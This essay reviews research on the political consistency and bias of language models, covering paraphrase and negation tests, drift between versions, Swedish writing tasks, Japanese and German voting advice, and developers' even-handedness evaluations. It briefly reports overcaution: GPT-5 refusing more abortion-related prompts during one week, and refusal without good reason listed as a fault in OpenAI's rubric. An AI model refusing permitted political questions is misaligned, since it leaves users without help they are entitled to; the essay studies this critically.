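Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about models' consistency. They used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, such as euthanasia and women's rights, and compared models' answers across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and four languages. They measured how much the probabilities of the options changed, using a variant of Jensen–Shannon divergence. A score of 0 means no change, and about 0.46 means that the answers flip completely between two options.

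Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as people, or more consistent. Across related questions on one topic, the average inconsistency was 0.19 for Llama 3 and 0.29 for 84 human participants. Llama 3's inconsistency was about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. Some of the inconsistency on euthanasia may be reasonable, since a person can find euthanasia morally acceptable and still oppose legalising it.

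The comparison with people favours the models. If a model goes from 60% "yes" to 40% "yes", its most likely answer has changed, but the ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, because its probabilities have hardly moved. The participants could only answer "yes" or "no", so an equally undecided person who changed sides would score 1. A model also counts as perfectly consistent if it has no stance and splits 50/50 on every question, which may be why the base version of Llama 3 scored 0.12, even better than the chat version.

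Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, set a stricter standard. They took 239 policy statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries and wrote three paraphrases, a negation and an opposite of each. To count as reliable, a model had to keep its stance across the paraphrases and when the two answer labels swapped places, and reverse it for the negation and the opposite. They sampled 30 answers to every prompt and required a clear majority, roughly 22 of the 30.

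They also gave 50 of the statements, with their variants, to six students. The table shows how well answers to the original statements agreed with answers to the variants, using Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A consistent respondent should have strongly negative values in the last two columns.

| | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |
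| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |

The best large model matched the students on paraphrases, which agrees with Moore and colleagues' finding. The two papers conflict mainly because Ceron and colleagues also tested reversals. Reversals reveal a tendency to agree, as do the reversed statements that Faulborn and colleagues used. A model with this tendency can still pass every paraphrase test.

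The last two columns probably exaggerate the gap between models and people. Kappa reaches −1 for a perfect reversal only if the respondent agrees with half of the original statements. A respondent who agrees with 80% of them and changes every answer when the statement is negated scores only −0.47. The models tended to agree with the statements, which may partly explain their weak values. However, this property of kappa does not explain why the two smallest models did no better than random answers on reversals.

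Debevc and colleagues measured how far a model's overall score on the Political Compass moved when the language changed. It often moved by 0.5 to 0.8 points, less than it would if one economic answer changed from one extreme to the other. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian moved scores about as much as French or German did, so the larger effects did not simply depend on how widely a language is used. The general direction of the scores mostly stayed the same across languages. A model playing a left-libertarian stayed closer to that corner of the compass than to the opposite one in every language tested.

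The prompt's language matters more when it is associated with one side of a dispute. Alali and colleagues found that, in disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to favour the country whose language the prompt used. Translation altered stances more than any other change they made to the prompts. When they reworded the English questions, at least one of three wordings produced the opposite stance in 42 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Some of those reversals could be due to chance, because the models answered each wording only once, at a high temperature.

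These findings are compatible. Large models usually keep their stance when a paraphrase preserves the meaning, and their average lean usually stays the same in translation. They are less consistent when a statement is negated, when the topic is divisive, or when the language itself suggests an answer. The models in the two 2024 papers are now old, so their failure rates should not be applied to current models, but the reversal test is still worth running.

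### Drift between versions

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed record of how models' answers changed during an election. From July to November 2024, the researchers asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost every day. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far that list was from the model's average for the same question.

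Answers changed abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October change affected only GPT-4o, and OpenAI had replaced the version behind that name at the time. Cen and colleagues could not explain the other two changes. The one on 3 September affected several models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Two competitors are unlikely to have updated their models on the same day, so the researchers' own set-up may have changed.

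The method also picks up differences in phrasing, so an abrupt change of this kind may not be a change of stance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict how men and women would vote both before and after 3 September, but in slightly different words. The change in late September was more substantive in at least one case, where the model began to add that lower-income voters may lean Democratic. Another jump, in GPT-4o with web search, probably occurred because the length limit cut off more of its answers.

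Later work has looked at whether the drift has a political direction. *Changing Tunes* (Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues, 2026) put 200 political questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The answers were generally neutral but moved slightly to the right, often when a company released a new version. They also became more hedged. The two trends could be related, because a left-leaning model that starts to hedge will move towards the centre without adopting any right-wing position. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) also found, based on 4,000 answers, that newer GPT versions appeared less left-leaning.

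Other properties have no steady trend. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored models on how consistent their sentiment and helpfulness were across politically opposed prompts. GPT-5 scored 64.7%, GPT-5.1 52.1%, GPT-5.2 43.0% and GPT-5.5 57.2%. A finding about one release therefore doesn't reliably apply to the next.

Some changes in a model's answers last only days. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, describe their system AI Watchman, which asks models the same questions every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion. A week later, its refusals were back to normal. The timing doesn't prove that the debate caused the change. Researchers who tested the model only that week would have mistaken an unusual refusal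 rate for its typical one, and they could not have gone back to collect the previous week's answers.

### How stable people's answers are

People don't always repeat their answers either. In a 1964 essay, the political scientist Philip Converse reported on Americans who answered the same policy questions two years apart. Only about 13 in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Christopher Achen later argued that vague questions caused much of this instability.

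People are much more consistent over a few minutes. If the six students' answers were evenly split, their kappa of 0.90 for paraphrases means that they gave the same answer about 19 times in 20. Chatbots that keep the sign of a score at least 96% of the time on one day are in the same range, but their task was different, and six students are a very small sample.

Converse's figure does not show that models are more stable than people. His two-year interval is far longer than Vasilyev's month, and a company may replace its model several times in two years. A person can also have a good reason to change sides, such as new evidence or losing a job. When an unchanged model with no access to new information answers an identical prompt differently, the difference is noise.

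### What a credible comparison should report

Researchers have to count their evidence correctly as well as collect enough of it. Six paraphrases of one question are not six independent questions, because a model that agrees with one version will probably agree with the others. With *n* questions, *m* paraphrases of each and a correlation *ρ* between answers to paraphrases of the same question, the effective number of independent answers is

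$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Kaplan used sets of 30 questions with six paraphrases each, or 180 prompts per set. If *ρ* were 0.6, the 180 answers would carry only as much information as 45 independent ones, and the true standard error would be twice the one calculated by treating all 180 as independent. Kaplan avoids this error by treating each question, with all its paraphrases, as a single unit of analysis, and cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

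No fixed number of runs suits every purpose, but a reader should be able to find the following:

| | What to do | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitions | Send each prompt many times, each time in a new chat; 30 answers give a standard error of up to 9 percentage points | The number of runs and the spread of answers, including refusals |
| Paraphrases | Use several wordings and at least one reversal | The full text of each, and how often the stance changed |
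| Orders | Shuffle the answer options and the questions, with some repeats in the same order on the same day | The effect of order, separately from chance |
| Languages | Have a fluent speaker check the translations | Results for each language, not only the average |
| Dates | Repeat the test on several days and again weeks later | Dates, exact model version, app or developer interface, and settings |

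A report that finds no change should state how large a change the test could have missed. Researchers should also publish the raw answers, because they may be impossible to collect again. Timoneda found that Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July differed in which users' questions about abortion they would answer and in what they said. Nobody can now check the February results, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

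## Whether questionnaire answers predict what models do in ordinary tasks

A model may answer a survey question the same way in every wording and every week, yet its answer may be a poor guide to how it writes an essay or advises a voter. Repeating a test shows only whether it is reliable. Researchers must separately check whether it is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. CivAI's case for caring about models' opinions depends on a link between the models' answers and their decisions.

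A questionnaire could predict models' behaviour in two ways, and it could do one well and the other badly. It could rank models correctly, so that the model with the most left-wing answers also writes the most left-wing essays. Or it could predict how one model varies between topics, so that a model that supports a wealth tax and opposes wolf hunting also writes more favourably about the tax than about the hunting.

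### Tests calibrated on people

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare giving a language model a personality test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

Psychologists choose and score the questions in such a test by studying how a particular population answers them, for example English-speaking adults. In the simplest version, a person's answer to question *i* is

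$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *ξ* is the hidden trait, such as extraversion, and *λ* is how strongly the trait affects the answer. The baseline *α* is the expected answer when the trait is zero, and *ε* is noise. Two populations' scores are comparable only if the questions measure the trait in the same way in both, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. If answers about enjoying parties and about talking to strangers are correlated in people but not in models, the sum of a model's answers does not measure extraversion.

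Sühr and colleagues also warn that a score similar to people's is weak evidence that a model has a human-like trait. In one sample, people's average scores on five personality traits were between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. If a test words half its questions in reverse and a model answers 4 to everything, the reversed answers count as 2, so the model's average is 3.0, which is within that range.

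Their examples are mostly about personality and intelligence, but the objection also applies to moral and political scales. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, for instance, gives a single score for authority because people's answers about obedience and tradition tend to go together. The objection is weaker for a single policy question. If a model answers that the rich should pay more tax, we can record that stance without assuming any hidden trait.

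The usual reply is that a test can be useful without measuring a human trait if it predicts behaviour. An employer who wants fair reference letters would value a questionnaire that identified the models most likely to write sexist ones, whether or not a model can have sexist attitudes. Sühr and colleagues also want tests for AI to predict behaviour, so much of the disagreement is about whether existing questionnaires do.

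### Prejudice tests, letters and housing advice

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared 17 models' scores on three psychological questionnaires with what the models did in related tasks.

| Trait | Questionnaire | Task | What the researchers looked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Agreement with statements such as "Women are too easily offended" | Write reference letters for men and women | Gender-stereotyped words |
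| Racism | Agreement that Black Americans' disadvantages come from a lack of effort | Recommend neighbourhoods in US cities | Better-off areas for white users than for Black users |
| Morality | The Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Advise on everyday dilemmas | Advice that upholds the value in question |

Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. For example, models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism, with a rank correlation of 0.47. But the scores correlated only weakly or negatively with behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, yet its letters for women were full of words about warmth and generosity. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but treat Black and white users more unequally when recommending housing.

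Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger safeguards that a request for a reference letter does not. This is plausible because developers have obvious reasons to train models to reject such statements.

The comparison included only 16 models, after one was excluded because it could not follow the task instructions, and many of them were different sizes of the same model. Even if all 16 were independent, an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about -0.5 to 0.5. Some of the scores were also unreliable. Reversing the order of the answer options left only 19% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers on the sexism test unchanged. Unreliable scores pull a correlation towards zero, though they can't explain a strongly negative one.

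The tasks may also have measured something different from the questionnaires. A letter that calls a woman warm is stereotyped, but much of the sexism questionnaire is about hostility, such as the belief that women seek power over men. The study is a good reason not to certify a model as unprejudiced just because it passed a questionnaire. It is weaker evidence about political questionnaires, and Jung and colleagues list political leaning among the traits that still need testing.

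### Stated values and chosen actions

Other researchers check whether one model's choices fit the values it endorses. *Exploring the value-action gap* (Lakerveld, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, adapts a method from Shen and colleagues (2025). Lakerveld combined 56 values, such as politeness, wealth and social justice, with 11 social topics to make 616 dilemmas. For each dilemma, a model rated its agreement with the value on a six-point scale. In a separate prompt, it chose one of six actions, three that upheld the value (mildly, moderately or strongly) and three that went against it. The models answered each question three times, with the options in a new order each time.

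Lakerveld reports results for six open-weight models from the Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and GPT-OSS families. Without a persona, their most common response to a value was to agree strongly (36%), but their most common action upheld it only mildly (32%). Lakerveld placed both the response and the action on a scale from −1 to 1, so the distance between them could be at most 2. The average distance ranged from 0.56 to 0.67 across the models.

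This gap is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it seems. If the six steps are evenly spaced, they are 0.4 apart, so the average gap is about one and a half steps. A model that strongly agrees with politeness and then chooses a mildly polite action has a gap of two steps without contradicting itself. Lakerveld's other measure is more informative because it depends only on whether the value and the action are on the same side. Qwen 3.6 27B scored about 0.69 on it, where 1 is perfect, so some of its choices went against what it had endorsed.

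Personas with moderate views reduced the average gap the most, from 0.64 to 0.38 for the same Qwen model. But two answers near the middle of their scales can't be far apart, so part of this improvement is automatic. Moderate personas also reduced Gemma 4 31B's gap but lowered its score for choosing the right side. Personas with strong and consistent views raised Qwen's score for choosing the right side to 0.80. Personas that combined traditional and secular beliefs, as many real people do, gave mixed results and widened GPT-OSS 20B's gap from 0.56 to 0.65.

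Both halves of this test are multiple choice, so the models only said what they would do. In the dilemmas about reporting a friend's crime, models' answers about their own conduct stayed close to their answers about what is right. Choosing an action in a dilemma may therefore be more like answering another questionnaire item than like acting.

### Swedish writing tasks

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, by a team led by Chalmers University of Technology, comes closer to ordinary use. In July and August 2026, the researchers had six models write Swedish texts about 107 policy proposals, most of them from three voting advice applications. The 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, tweets, essays and policy briefs, came from templates based on real user requests. For each proposal and task, the models received a neutral request, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that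 called it a bad idea, which made 148,302 requests across the six models.

Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each text, and the researchers converted its labels to a scale from +2 (only arguments in favour) to −2 (only arguments against). They had not finished checking these labels against human judgments.

With neutral prompts, the OpenAI model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok 4.3 wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour of 50 proposals, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so for 38. No model wrote mostly against any proposal, although the list included proposals from both the left and the right.

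The models apparently tended to support whatever the prompt proposed, much as they tend to agree with questionnaire statements. The five models other than Grok supported proposals from opposite sides, averaging +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. The prompts may have encouraged this, since the paper's example of a neutral request is for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already implies support.

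Comparisons between models are safer, because all six received the same prompts.

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Require health and school staff to report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Deport foreign nationals immediately, even for minor offences | +1.43 | +0.63 |
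| Allow prison sentences for children | +1.40 | +0.63 |

Grok's tendency to write one-sided texts could explain some of these gaps, since it would exaggerate support that the other models also gave. It can't explain the gap on a third legal gender, where Grok took the opposite side. Grok's scores across all 107 proposals also had an average correlation of only 0.63 with the other models' scores, while the averages for the other models ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. Grok's writing therefore had a distinct political pattern, and it was more conservative than the other models' writing on migration, crime and gender.

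The evidence that the other five are centrist is weaker than the headline of Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), implies. The researchers compared the texts with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on 97 of the proposals. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, at an average distance of 1.45 to 1.52 points, and Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. But the differences between parties were not statistically significant for any model.

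The distance measure also favors parties with mild positions when a model is balanced. The parties' positions are coded as −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0, so a model that wrote a perfectly balanced text every time would be 1 point from every mild position and 2 points from every strong one. The party with the most mild positions would therefore come out closest, whatever its politics. This matters most for the OpenAI model, which seems to be in the middle mainly because it rarely took a side.

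Models usually argue for the side the user specifies. When the prompt called the proposal a good idea, 83 to 93% of each model's texts argued for it, and when the prompt called it a bad idea, 97 to 99% argued against it. A model's default lean therefore matters mostly when the request doesn't specify a side.

The researchers did not give the six models the voting advice questionnaires, so the study can't show directly whether questionnaire answers predict the texts. Giving the models the questionnaires would be a simple next step, since the proposals are the same. A change of task can matter, as it seemed to when Barmettler's models moved from a questionnaire to referendum votes.

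### Voting advice in Japan

A recommendation to a voter depends on the voter's views as well as the model's. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked models 36,300 times which of 11 parties an invented voter should choose, during the last week of Japan's February 2026 election. They used GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast. The models could search the web, and one version of Grok could also search the social network X. Each prompt gave the voter's gender and region and, in 24 of 25 conditions, a left- or right-leaning position on the issue that mattered most to them.

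The table shows how many percentage points a left-leaning position added to the share of answers that recommended the Japanese Communist Party, compared with prompts that gave no position.

| Voter's position | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast (no X search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the pacifist article of the constitution | +66 | +37 | +97 |
| Ban political donations from companies | +85 | +88 | +98 |
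| Be cautious about an espionage law | +67 | +85 | +91 |
| Abolish the consumption tax on food | −7 | +6 | −2 |

Left-leaning positions raised the Communist share in all five set-ups on nine of the 12 issues. The exceptions were the consumption tax, relations with China and foreign workers. When a voter wanted more foreign workers, GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party.

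These results don't necessarily reflect a political preference. If a voter opposes changing the constitution, a neutral adviser should name a party that also opposes it, and the Communist Party does. The set-ups mostly recommended the Liberal Democrats to voters who supported the change. When the prompt gave no position, none of the five set-ups recommended the Communists in more than about 7% of answers, and three recommended the Liberal Democrats in 41 to 50%.

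Miyazaki and Hall attribute the models' choice of the Communists over other left-wing parties with the same positions to the sources the models could reach. The Communist Party's website is fully open and includes its newspaper, *Akahata*, while major Japanese newspapers try to block AI companies' software. The models cited the party's site among their most frequent sources and sometimes labelled its pages as news media.

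Some of their data fit this explanation poorly. Grok cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source, yet it recommended the Communists more readily than GPT-5 Mini did on most of the issues. The pattern also persisted when the researchers repeated the test in March with web search turned off, though it weakened considerably for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not for GPT-4o Mini or Grok. For newer models, a left-leaning position had about the same average effect with search as without (56 and 60 points for GPT-5.4, and 43 and 42 for Claude Opus 4.6).

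Live search can therefore be only part of the cause. The party's open website may also have been prominent in the models' training text. The order of the options may have mattered too, since models often favour options because of their position. Every prompt listed the parties in the same order, with the Communists ahead of Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democratic Party, the two parties closest to them. Shuffling the list would have tested this. A real preference for the Communists is also possible, since it would show in a choice between equally suitable parties, but the results can be explained without it.

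A similar experiment in Germany found errors in the other direction. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 election. The information covered taxes, immigration and climate policy, and how much each issue mattered to the voter. They compared the model's advice with a formula that picks the party *j* with the highest value of

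$$-\sum_i w_i\,|x_i - z_{ij}|$$

where *x* is the voter's position on issue *i*, *z* is the party's position according to experts, and *w* is the importance of the issue to the voter. The model agreed with the formula for just under 70% of voters. But it recommended the right-wing AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and it hardly ever recommended the left-wing party Die Linke.

On German questionnaires, models' answers have generally been closest to those of parties on the left, so those answers would not have predicted extra recommendations for the AfD. The models and issues differ, but the result suggests that a model's own answers poorly predict the mistakes it makes when matching other people to parties. Both experiments also required the model to name a party, while the ChatGPT app almost never endorsed a candidate in the Princeton audit.

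### How developers test for even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic now test their models' political behaviour with open-ended requests instead of questionnaires. OpenAI described its method in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025). The test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI details progress in reducing political bias in LLMs, including GPT-5*. Some prompts are neutral and others are emotionally charged.

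OpenAI's grading system scores each response for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side when several deserve coverage
- refusing to answer without good reason

The models were close to objective on neutral prompts and moderately biased on charged ones. MediaPost reports that when the models showed bias, they usually expressed a personal opinion, gave one-sided coverage or amplified the user's slant. Refusals and dismissiveness were rare. GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models.

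OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed signs of political bias. That figure is hard to interpret because most conversations are not about politics. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The test also left out web search, so it would miss any problem that comes from a model's sources, such as the one Miyazaki and Hall suspect in Japan.

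Anthropic's method compares responses to pairs of opposed requests. One prompt might ask for an essay in favour of stricter voter identification laws, and the other for one against them. Anthropic wants Claude to treat both sides "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). It has reported results from such tests for each of its models since February 2025. The version it released in November 2025 has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, according to *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests* (Stephen's Lighthouse).

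A grading model checks whether the two responses are equally good, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refused. Counting refusals separately matters because a model that refused both requests would be even-handed but not useful. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched or outperformed competing models, according to Fortune.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself was the grader in that test. To check its grades, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders' results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The graders therefore applied different standards of equal treatment, so Anthropic had a lot of influence over the result because it wrote the test, supplied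 the grader and competed in the ranking. Anthropic did publish the test, which lets others repeat it with a different grader.

### Balance and public opinion

Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). The developers' tests measure bias as unequal treatment of opposing sides, whereas agreement scores measure how closely a model's answers match public opinion, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

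Suppose 80% of the public supports a policy and 20% opposes it. Three invented models answer a survey question about the policy many times and also write essays for and against it.

| Model | Survey answers in support | Essays | Agreement score with the public | Even-handed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Better in favour than against | 1.00 | No |
| B | 50% | Equally good | 0.70 | Yes |
| C | 100% | Equally good | 0.80 | Yes |

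Model A matches public opinion perfectly but gives the minority worse help. Model C always takes the same side in the survey, yet it would pass a test of paired essays. Its survey answers would wrongly suggest that it writes worse essays for opponents of the policy.

Which standard matters depends on the use. A pollster who wants synthetic respondents needs something like model A's survey answers, and essay quality doesn't matter. A student who has to argue the unpopular side of a debate needs model B or C. B and C are quite different for someone who asks the model directly what it thinks of the policy. The paired essays would not show that difference, but OpenAI's test could, because it counts a personal political opinion as a fault.
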